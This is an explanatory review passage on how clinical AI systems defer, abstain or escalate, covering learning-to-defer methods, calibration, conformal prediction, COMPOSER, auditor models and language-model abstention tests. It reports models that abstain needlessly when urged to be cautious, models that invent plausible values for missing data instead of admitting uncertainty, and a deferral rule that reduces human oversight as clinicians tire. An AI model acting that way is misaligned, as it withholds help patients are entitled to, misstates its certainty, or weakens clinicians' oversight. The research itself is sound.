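Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version, which they credit to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. One part of the model gives an answer and another part, the rejector, decides whether to use that answer or the clinician's. The training data contain the correct answer and the clinician's answer for each case. The model pays a penalty of 1 whenever whoever was in charge got it wrong. The rule that minimises the average penalty is to defer when

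P(clinician is right on this case) ≥ P(the system's most likely answer is right).

A system that is only 60% sure should still answer if the clinician would be right 55% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should defer to a clinician who would be right 99% of the time. Clinicians can outperform even the best possible model because a person at the bedside may know things that are never recorded.

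A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, so the standard method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training pushes the model towards the correct answer in every case, and towards "defer" only when the clinician was right.

This version of the rule treats all errors alike, which is a poor fit for deterioration. Suppose the system is 82% sure that a patient doesn't need help, and clinicians judge such patients correctly 80% of the time. The system keeps the case because it is more likely to be right, so no clinician comes. But the patient's 18% chance of needing help is above the 15% threshold that applies when a missed escalation has a weight of 10. A designer has to include the unequal weights of different errors in the penalty, or the model will learn to be accurate rather than safe.

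Boominathan and colleagues did build unequal goals into their work on antibiotics. A doctor treating a urinary infection must choose a drug days before the laboratory reports which drugs will work. Broad-spectrum drugs work more often, but overusing them breeds resistance. The laboratory later tested each of the 15,806 specimens against all four drugs in the study, so the researchers knew what every choice would have done. They didn't need a simulator or an estimate from records, which is rare in this field.

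They gave each drug a reward: *w* if it worked, plus 1 − *w* if it was not broad-spectrum. They then added "defer" as one more action, with the reward

r(defer) = r(the drug the doctor chose) + λ,

where λ is a small bonus. With *w* = 0.92, a narrow-spectrum drug that works earns 1 and a broad-spectrum drug that works earns 0.92. Let λ be 0.05. If the doctor chose the narrow drug, deferring earns 1.05 and the system should stay out. If the doctor chose the broad drug when a narrow one would have worked, deferring earns 0.97 and the system does better by stepping in. In use, the policy doesn't know which drug would work or what the doctor will choose, so it has to learn from the patient's record where doctors tend to go wrong.

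The researchers trained the policies on specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. As the bonus rose, the share of cases left to doctors went from 45% to 85%, and the system's rate of ineffective prescriptions on the cases it kept went from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points below the doctors' rate. But a system that defers more can look better on the cases it keeps while helping fewer patients, because it decides fewer cases. On the test set, these rates work out to about 43 ineffective prescriptions avoided at 45% deferral and about 18 at 85%.

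The sign of λ also matters. Boominathan and colleagues reward the system for deferring because a doctor is already making the decision, and every intervention by the software is another alert for a tired doctor to read. On a ward at night there may be no doctor present, so deferring means fetching one and should carry a penalty instead of a bonus. Anyone reusing a deferral method needs to know who is in charge of the patient if the system does nothing.

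### Deferring now or one step later

A rule designed for single decisions can hand over too late. If the system's next dose will do no visible harm for an hour, a rule based only on the next hour won't trigger a handover, and by the time it does, the patient may be much harder to treat. Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer to hand over before the patient reaches that point.

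The method starts with a treatment policy that nobody may change, perhaps because a regulator approved it in that form. It also has records of how clinicians at the new hospital treat patients. For each state a patient can be in, and each moment, it asks whether to let the policy act or to hand this one step to the clinician. Later steps may go to either of them. The comparison is therefore between deferring now and putting off the decision to defer by one step. It works as follows:

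1. Use the records to estimate how patients change after each treatment. Because the data are limited, keep a range of plausible patient models instead of a single best one, and estimate a separate set for each time step in case patients respond differently later on.
2. Draw a sample of these models. Joshi and colleagues drew 200.
3. Begin at the last time step and work backwards, so that the later decisions about deferral are already in place when the method considers an earlier one.
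4. In each sampled model, calculate the expected total reward if the policy acts now, and the expected total reward if the clinician does. Subtract a deferral cost *c* from the clinician's.
5. Count the share of sampled models in which the policy's figure is lower. If that share is above a threshold τ, defer.

Here is an invented example with two decisions, one now and one in half an hour. The reward is the percentage chance that the patient avoids intensive care, and the deferral cost is 5 points. In half an hour the patient will be either better or critical. A patient who is better has a 95% chance whoever is in charge, so the system has no reason to defer. A critical patient has a 30% chance under the policy and 60% under a clinician, so the system will defer then.

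If a clinician takes over now, the chance of becoming critical is 10%. The expected reward is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, or 86.5 after the deferral cost. If the policy continues, the chance of becoming critical is uncertain, and five sampled models disagree about it:

| Chance of becoming critical if the policy continues | Reward if the policy continues | Reward for deferring now, after cost | Is waiting worse? |
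| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 77.5 | 86.5 | Yes |
| 40% | 81.0 | 86.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 84.5 | 86.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 88.0 | 86.5 | No |
| 10% | 91.5 | 86.5 | No |

Waiting is worse than deferring in three of the five models, a fraction of 0.6, so the system defers now if τ = 0.4 and waits if τ = 0.8. Raising *c* to 12 lowers the reward for deferring to 79.5, so waiting is worse in only one model. A rule that considered only the next half hour would never defer at the first decision, because no patient in the example reaches intensive care before the second decision.

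The setting *c* determines how large an improvement must be to justify a clinician's time, and τ determines how sure the system must be of getting that improvement. A cautious hospital would set both low.

### What the experiments found

Joshi and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none of which involves deterioration on a ward. The first is an artificial world with eight states, where the policy's mistakes in harmless-looking states lead to a bad one. The second is a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Ten virtual adolescents receive insulin over 24 hours while their bodies gradually change to resemble those of other patients, so a policy learned earlier no longer suits them. The third uses records of 32,960 people with HIV, whose virus can evolve resistance to a drug, for two case studies of when to switch from the policy's drugs to ones that clinicians or guidelines recommend.

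The figures below are average total rewards, with the share of decisions handed over in brackets. Higher rewards are better, but each column uses a different scale, so rewards can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Artificial world | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Clinician alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
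| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| Same, but looking one step ahead | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Same, but assuming patients never change | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
| Same, but with one patient model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
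| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Handing over permanently | 3.04 (51%) | 13.27 (0%) | – | – |

The full method has the highest reward in every column. It can do better than the clinician alone because the policy is better than the clinician in some states. In the first HIV case, its lead over the clinician is within the margin of error.

Looking ahead made a large difference in the artificial world and with HIV, but almost none in diabetes. Joshi and colleagues explain that insulin acts soon, so a rule that considers only the near future accounts for most of what matters. Deterioration could resemble either case, since low oxygen shows within minutes, while too much fluid may take hours to cause trouble. Using many patient models instead of one made a difference only with HIV, where the data left more uncertainty.

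Some of these results are weaker than they appear in the table. In the artificial world and the diabetes simulator, Joshi and colleagues could run each policy and observe the outcome. For HIV, they had to run each policy in a model estimated from the records, and they acknowledge that the results may be biased if that model is biased. The "clinician" in the diabetes simulator is a second learned policy, not a doctor, and it occasionally acts at random.

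The reported rewards also leave out the penalty for deferring. The best diabetes results came with a penalty of *c* = 0.01, which is almost negligible on a scale where the total reward is about 37. Handing over 40% of decisions made every 15 minutes comes to about 38 consultations per patient per day, more than any ward could provide. The experiments also included higher penalties, and the method generally gave the best reward for a given amount of deferral, but the headline figures assume unlimited clinicians.

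In the main method, a clinician decides one step and the policy may take the next. In practice, a doctor who has come to a deteriorating patient usually stays in charge for a while. The method that Joshi and colleagues built for lasting handovers did worse than their clinician alone, as the row for permanent handover shows. That method had no knowledge of how the clinician would act, so its failure doesn't prove that lasting handovers are bad. But it is unclear how well the main method would work if every call committed a clinician for an hour.

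### Clinicians who are late, tired or busy

Sequential Learning-to-Defer assumes that the clinician who takes over will act as clinicians did in the records. Joshi and colleagues say the method can allow for some departures from this assumption, but they leave large ones to future work. A doctor just summoned by an alarm may know less about the patient than the doctors in the records did. Because the sickest patients get the most treatment, the records can also make clinicians' treatments look worse than they are, in which case the system will defer too rarely.

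The method also assumes that the clinician takes over at once, although ward staff often take more than an hour to acknowledge an alert. Suppose the clinician in the two-step example takes half an hour to arrive. Calling now brings someone in time for the second decision, but calling at the second decision is too late, and a critical patient has only the policy's 30% chance. This delay makes waiting worse than calling in four of the five models instead of three. In the model with a 20% chance of becoming critical, waiting gives 82 and calling gives 83 after subtracting the penalty for calling. A system that assumes an instant response will therefore tend to wait too long before calling.

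Clinicians' performance also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore trained deferral rules that change over time, including one version that also receives the clinician's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested the rules on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the day, partly recovers at midday and recovers less towards the end of the week. The combined system had an 83.7% chance of ranking an X-ray with a given abnormality above one without it, compared with 79.2% under a fixed rule.

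The researchers exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain with a real radiologist would probably be smaller. The simulated radiologist's accuracy also depends only on the time, so sending more cases doesn't worsen the fatigue. On a ward, a system that calls too often may wear out the people it relies on.

As the radiologist tires, the system defers fewer cases. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight just when the model may be wrong. The system also gets feedback on the radiologist's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered. Keeping the case may still be the best choice for an X-ray, but when a patient needs someone at the bedside, a tired doctor is a reason to call a different one, an option none of these methods includes.

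Interruptions are even harder to account for. Sequential Learning-to-Defer gives every deferral the same penalty, *c*, so the tenth call in an hour counts no more than the first. It also models only one patient, so it can't represent the harm to another patient whose doctor leaves to answer the call. A single value of *c* could approximate these effects on an average day, but it would be wrong on the busy days when mistakes are most likely.

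### When no treatment plan is acceptable

A system can also abstain because none of its options is acceptable. Kim and Jang's "chance-constrained" method, for example, chooses among a fixed list of treatment strategies, using estimates of how well patients do under each one and how much treatment they receive in total. It discards every strategy whose chance of exceeding a treatment budget is above a stated tolerance and recommends the best of those that remain. If none remains, it reports that the problem is infeasible and makes no recommendation.

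The method uses the chance of going over the budget because strategies with the same average number of treatments can differ in that chance. For example, two strategies might each give one treatment on average over two steps. One tosses a coin once and treats at both steps or at neither. The other tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to treat. With a budget of one treatment, the first goes over half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

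Kim and Jang argue that declining is informative because the user learns that the budget can't be met at the chosen level of risk. At a tolerance of 5%, the method declined in 2.9% of cases in an environment built from real intensive care data with artificial outcomes, and in 20.7% of cases in a simulation of engine maintenance. It never declined in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, probably because one of the listed strategies gave almost no treatment. That strategy fits any budget, so the method can always recommend it, even if patients do badly under it.

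The sepsis results show how much this can reduce survival. The best strategy that stayed within a budget of 12 treatments on average kept 79.9% of patients alive. With a tolerance of 20% and some error in the estimates, the chance-constrained method chose strategies with survival about 27 percentage points lower. A rule that looked only at estimated averages lost 3.5 points, though its choices went over the budget 42.7% of the time. A strict limit makes sense for a drug that becomes toxic as it accumulates, but it is much harder to justify for antibiotics and ventilation in sepsis, where a doctor would normally exceed the budget to save the patient.

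In the terms used for ward systems, this method abstains. It refuses because of the treatment budget, not doubt about the patient, and it doesn't hand the case to anyone. A hospital would have to add its own rule for paging a clinician when the result is infeasible, and perhaps a minimum acceptable survival rate so that "treat almost nobody" no longer counts as a solution. Even then, the method could decline only before treatment begins, because it chooses a strategy once, at the start, and doesn't choose again as treatment uses up the budget.

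## How can a system recognise that it does not know?

An escalation threshold is reliable only if the probability it is applied to is accurate. If a model gives the example patient a 5% chance of needing a clinician when the true figure is 40%, the system won't call anyone, and nothing in its output will look wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect an unreliable output before anyone acts on it.

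### Three reasons to abstain

A patient may be unlike anyone in the training data. NEWS2 excludes pregnant women, but a model trained on other adults will usually still produce a number for a pregnant patient. Maximin Lange of King's College London told the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that language models gave unfamiliar patients the same numeric confidence as textbook cases. More readings don't help much here, because the model has no sound basis for interpreting them, so the patient needs a clinician or a different tool.

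In other cases, the system lacks one decisive fact, such as whether the example patient retains carbon dioxide. If it cannot access the patient's history, it should ask for that fact.

The evidence can also be complete but ambiguous. Suppose every measurement is available, and half of all past patients with the same readings deteriorated. Further questions won't show whether the current patient will deteriorate. But a probability of 50% may be exactly right, and it is high enough for the system to escalate, even if it withholds a diagnosis.

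A single "uncertainty score" can mix all three reasons together, which makes it hard to decide what to do next.

### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers commonly measure it by grouping cases with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is called the expected calibration error.

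Suppose a system predicts whether each of ten patients will need intensive care within a day. The table ranks the patients by the system's confidence in its answer. The last two columns of each row give the results if the system answers for that patient and everyone above, and abstains on the rest.

| Patient | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
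| A | 99% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| B | 97% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| C | 95% | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| D | 93% | No | 40% | 25% |
| E | 91% | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| F | 75% | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| G | 70% | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| H | 65% | No | 80% | 25% |
| I | 60% | No | 90% | 33% |
| J | 55% | No | 100% | 40% |

For patients A to E, the average confidence is 95% and the accuracy is 80%, a gap of 15 points. For F to J, the figures are 65% and 40%, a gap of 25 points. The groups are the same size, so the calibration error is the simple average of the two gaps, 20 points.

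Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means the error rate among the answers, not the danger to the patient. In this example, abstaining on H, I and J cuts the error rate from 40% to 14%. Giving up coverage to make fewer errors is called selective prediction. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) cites work on it from 2010 by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener.

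Selective prediction needs confidence scores that rank the doubtful cases last, whereas an escalation threshold needs well-calibrated probabilities. Subtracting 20 points from every score would lower the calibration error to 5 points but leave the patients in the same order, so the curve wouldn't change. A system that stated 60% confidence for everyone would have no calibration error, since it is right six times in ten, but its scores would be useless for choosing when to abstain.

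Patient D shows a weakness of relying on stated confidence. The system is 93% confident about D and wrong, and avoiding that error would mean abstaining on at least seven of the ten patients. The curve also leaves out what happens to patients on whom the system abstains. At 70% coverage the system is 86% accurate on the patients it answers for, but if H, I and J are deteriorating and nobody attends to them, that figure doesn't include three missed escalations.

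### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency. It checks the model's confidence against past cases, so that confidence doesn't need to be well calibrated.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three answers: routine care, urgent review and emergency. Nine past patients, whom the model did not see in training, have known outcomes. The method works as follows:

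1. For each past patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high result means the model was badly surprised. Say the nine results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85.
2. Choose how often the set must include the right answer, say 80% of the time, and take the eighth result, 0.60, as the limit.
3. For a new patient, include every answer whose own result is at most 0.60, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.40.

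The eighth result is the right limit because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, their result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight.

| Routine | Urgent | Emergency | Answers in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Routine |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | Routine, urgent |
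| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | None |

A set with one answer suggests that the system can act. If the set has two answers, the model can't distinguish between them, and if it is empty, no answer has enough support. A designer could treat either of the last two results as a reason to abstain.

The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble past ones, so it fails for the unfamiliar patients who most need it. It also holds only on average across all patients. If one patient in twenty is an emergency, the sets could leave out "emergency" for every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. One remedy is to make a separate comparison for each outcome, so that correct results for the healthy majority can't offset failures among the sick.

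### How COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate"

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it, makes this kind of separate comparison. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* that no existing sepsis model had a built-in way to detect unfamiliar cases.

Every hour, COMPOSER receives up to 34 vital signs and laboratory results, along with their trends and some background details. It moves each measurement closer to the average as the reading gets older. At the initial training setting, a day-old reading keeps about 54% of its distance from the average. An old abnormal result therefore gradually comes to look normal. Treating missing values as normal lowered accuracy in Vera Zúñiga's experiment, so COMPOSER needs some protection against records with too little recent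 data.

A neural network then condenses the record into a short list of numbers, which COMPOSER compares with two stored collections of past examples, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. For each collection, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If only 30 of 1,000 septic examples are that unusual, the share is 0.03, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the case doesn't fit the septic collection. If the case fits at least one collection, COMPOSER passes it to its sepsis predictor. Otherwise, it labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

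The developers built the collections by leaving out examples that had too much missing data or on which the model did badly. They tried various cut-offs and kept those that gave the best results when missed sepsis counted for more than false alarms. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that the patient is unusual or that too much of their data is missing, and a nurse can't tell which from the label alone.

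### What the retrospective tests found

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from two American university hospital systems, in San Diego and Atlanta, divided into three intensive care cohorts and three emergency department cohorts. They trained the model only on San Diego patients. They did all their testing on stored records, leaving trials in live care for later, and they say the model is not optimised for general wards.

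| Setting | Hours rejected, patients without sepsis | Hours rejected, patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

In the Atlanta intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency departments, the rates were 0.038 and 0.172. The reductions of about 86% and 78% can't be credited to abstention alone, because the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's handling of old readings, and the paper gives no result for COMPOSER with only the rejection step removed.

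The 86% cut in false alarms is hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct in Atlanta intensive care, which was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If the paper had counted both models' alarms in the same way throughout, these figures would mean that most of the true alarms had disappeared too. COMPOSER still flagged 91% of septic patients there at least once, so the paper probably calculated the two measures on different bases.

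The comparison with a commercial sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, is also mixed. In intensive care in San Diego, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms (0.029 per patient-hour against 0.132). In the emergency department, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.05, and a larger share of Epic's alarms were correct (35.9% against 20.8%). COMPOSER warned earlier, at a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotic order, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's alert.

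### What should happen to a rejected patient who is deteriorating?

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. If the screen shows no alert in either case, rejecting a case as indeterminate has the same practical effect as predicting low risk.

Rejection does little harm if it lasts an hour and the next reading produces an alarm. It is more serious for patients whom COMPOSER rejected at every hour in the period when an alarm would have counted. In the median cohort, they made up 1.1% of septic patients. The problem may be larger in practice, because the researchers excluded anyone without a heart rate or blood pressure reading before predictions began, and those patients have some of the hospital records with the least data.

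Calling a doctor for every rejection isn't a good answer either. If 40 of 1,000 hourly checks in intensive care were on patients developing sepsis, COMPOSER would reject about 5 of those 40 and about 250 of the other 960, at the reported rates. Only 2% of the rejected checks would concern sepsis, far below the 15% threshold that applies when a missed escalation has a weight of 10.

A less demanding response makes more sense. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating indeterminate cases by their risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a record with too much missing data could prompt a new blood test. A hospital could also escalate if COMPOSER keeps rejecting a case for several hours. A simple rule that doesn't depend on the model should keep running too. The example patient's NEWS2 score of 7 requires an emergency call whether or not COMPOSER recognises the case.

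### Auditor models that hide doubtful predictions

A hospital can train a second model to check a predictor's output instead of building a measure of uncertainty into the predictor itself. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested such "auditors" in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. The auditors hide a prediction from the clinician if it is likely to be wrong or its uncertainty is very high.

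At emergency triage, the predictor estimated whether a patient would die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers used 60,361 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and 393,576 from a Boston hospital. About 6% of patients had one of these outcomes. A separate task was to predict, at discharge, whether a patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days.

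The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their reactions to the predictions were simulated by two rules. Clinicians could change their minds only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they did. When it did, they always accepted the prediction if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time. At triage, accepting a warning moved the patient up to one of the two most urgent of five levels.

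The table gives the chance that each arrangement ranked a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not. The ranges cover three kinds of auditor.

| Arrangement | Triage, Nashville | Triage, Boston | Discharge, Nashville | Discharge, Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician alone | 77.2% | 80.4% | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| Model alone | 86.8% | 88.1% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Clinician sees every prediction | 79.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
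| Auditor hides doubtful predictions | 77.3–78.4% | 80.6–81.1% | 90.5–91.4% | 88.5–91.7% |

At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions led to slightly better results than clinicians achieved alone, but worse results than showing every prediction. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, the auditors prevented most of the damage that the model would otherwise have done. A hospital would therefore need to know whether the model or the clinicians are better at a task before deciding whether an auditor is worthwhile.

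The triage result partly follows from the rules of the simulation. The simulated clinicians ignored reassuring predictions, so an auditor could affect the result only by removing a warning. Some auditors removed far too many. When Brown and colleagues replaced the predictor with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time, triage with one of the auditors was no better than the clinician's alone.

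Brown and colleagues found similar results when they varied the 20% acceptance rate, but they didn't test dropping either rule. They also warn that old records can make a good decision look bad, for example when urgent triage leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. The simulation leaves out how clinicians would respond to a missing prediction. They might ignore a tool that appears only some of the time, or assume that any prediction they see must be right.

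### Giving language models an option to abstain

Language models can say that they decline to answer, so the simplest approach is to give them that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test based on about 2,000 medical exam questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with the most important fact removed, and one with both changes. The paper measures uncertainty by the size of the conformal set of answers needed to include the right one 90% of the time.

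Adding the option to abstain raised measured uncertainty more than removing the key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Machcha and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should offer an explicit way to abstain. However, part of the measured increase occurs because an extra option allows a larger answer set. In one group of tests, GPT-4o-mini's sets contained all five answers before the option was added and all six afterwards, which is not evidence of better judgement.

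The models abstained much less often than the uncertainty results might suggest. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models never abstained, even when the key fact was missing. In a sample of answers from Qwen models, annotators judged that abstaining was right for 38 of 49 altered questions, and the models abstained on 5 of those 38. The instructions may have discouraged abstention, since they stated that one option was correct and asked for the models' best effort.

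The wording of the option matters too. In *CLEAR* (2026), models abstained less often when the option was phrased with less authority, and only 4 of 17 behaved logically when the answers included "I don't know". When the correct answer was removed in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), most models chose a wrong answer even though they could have selected "insufficient information". Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* and found that models almost never abstained. A hospital can't assume that one confidence threshold will fix this everywhere, because Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of a model's uncertainty varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question.

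Yang and Wu replaced the single option to abstain with two options, asking for another fact or deferring to a clinician. They gave three newer models 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more in half the cases, though nothing in its input indicated that the evidence was complete.

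Qwen's questions weren't clearly useful. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after an answer to its own question and 57% of the time after a randomly chosen fact, but Yang and Wu treat this difference as inconclusive. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after its own questions (65% correct, against 67%). Allowing it to ask or defer prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made by a version that could only decide or abstain, but also lost 43 of that version's 105 correct ones. The data don't specify the correct action for each case, so the study can't establish how often asking or deferring was the right choice.

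### When missing information doesn't matter

Tests like MedAbstain reward a model for abstaining when a fact is missing. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) object in *ClinDet-Bench* that a sound judgement can still be possible when the record is incomplete. Their 94 cases use 16 clinical scores, and the model must decide whether the patient meets a threshold, does not meet it, or can't be classified.

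One case concerns the Apgar score, which rates a newborn from 0 to 2 on each of five signs. A total of 7 or more counts as normal.

| Sign | Description | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Pink all over | 2 |
| Heart rate | 110 beats a minute | 2 |
| Response to stimulation | Crying vigorously | 2 |
| Breathing | Irregular | 1 |
| Muscle tone | Not recorded | 0 to 2 |
| Total | | 7 to 9 |

The total is normal whatever the muscle tone, so the correct answer is that the newborn meets the threshold. GPT-5.2 gave the right points for each of the four recorded signs but didn't add them up, and it answered "Unable to determine" because one item was missing. A midwife would still want to check the baby's muscle tone, because it could change the care even though it can't change the classification.

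Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were almost always right. The next table shows how accurate five of them were on incomplete cases, first when they reasoned step by step and then when they were also told to be cautious. The cautious prompt included the claim that the user would go to prison for any mistakes.

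| Model | Missing item can't matter | Same, urged to be cautious | Missing item could matter | Same, urged to be cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |

Each percentage rests on only 21 to 30 cases, so small differences mean little. Urging caution made Llama 4 Maverick abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't, which is the clearest example of the trade-off between premature judgement and needless abstention. Gemini 3 Pro improved on the cases it couldn't settle without getting worse on the others, so the trade-off isn't inevitable for every model, contrary to what Watanabe and colleagues argue. For scores with fixed rules, ordinary code can avoid the trade-off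 altogether, as in Vera Zúñiga's system.

The most common mistake, in 102 of 125 wrong answers, was to assume a plausible value for a missing item. In one case, a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis scored 0 on four items of an eight-item severity score, and the other four items were missing. His total could be anything from 0 to 4, and 3 counts as severe. Gemini 3 Pro answered that he did not meet the threshold because three abnormal results were unlikely. The correct answer was that this could not yet be determined.

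But the missing blood tests would not justify waiting to call someone. According to the case description, he is alert and has a respiratory rate of 24 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 97% on room air, a blood pressure of 100/60, a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 37.8 °C. These give a NEWS2 score of 6, which calls for an urgent assessment. A system could rightly abstain from judging how severe his pancreatitis is, but it should still escalate.

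## How is the timing of an escalation measured?

An escalation can be correct but come too late to help. Many studies report only whether a system escalated the right patients, so they count an escalation with ten hours to spare the same as one with ten minutes to spare. Researchers have added timing measures, but some can make a slow system appear to give more warning.

### Counting right and wrong calls

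Sensitivity is the share of patients needing escalation for whom the system escalates, and the missed-escalation rate is the share for whom it doesn't. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it doesn't escalate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need escalation, and a system escalates for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Its sensitivity is 80%, its missed-escalation rate is 20% and its specificity is 90%, but only 40 of its 135 escalations (30%) are for patients who need it.

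These measures assume that each case has one right action. In Zheng and colleagues' test set, escalation is the reference action in 100 episodes, but the answer key also lists another action as acceptable in 20 of them. Sensitivity counts only escalation as correct, so a model could lose up to 20 percentage points for acceptable choices.

In emergency medicine, "under-triage" means giving a patient too low a level of urgency, and "over-triage" means giving one too high. Under-triage is usually the same as the missed-escalation rate, but researchers calculate over-triage in two ways. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* covers 2,508 injured patients, 384 of them severely injured. The criteria for calling a trauma team applied to 1,802 patients, of whom 1,462 had no severe injury, so the study reports over-triage of 81%. Dividing the same 1,462 by all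 2,124 patients without severe injuries gives 69%. According to *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, the American College of Surgeons wants over-triage below 35% and under-triage below 5%. A hospital could meet the over-triage target under one definition and miss it under the other.

Definitions of under-triage vary as well. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests that the lowest may come from a stricter definition limited to harm.

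How a system has to answer can also change its score. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool under-triaged none of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it fails when urgency depends on how an illness is progressing.

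Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame much of the result on the requirement to pick one of four letters. They gave five other models an asthma case 25 times with the four letters and 25 times with free-text answers. Three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of the letter runs and in every free-text run. The other two were right every time in both formats. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used language models to grade the free-text answers, so they haven't shown that the tool is safe. But their experiment gives reason to doubt that the 52% figure is a fixed property of the tool.

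### Windows and lead times

A simple way to account for timing is to decide in advance when an alarm is useful. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) did this in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, using an older early warning score, MEWS, to predict "code blue" events (cardiac arrests and similar emergencies) from the records of intensive care patients in San Francisco. Their acceptable window runs between two times before the event, t_min and t_max. An alarm before the window is early, and one between t_max and the event is late.

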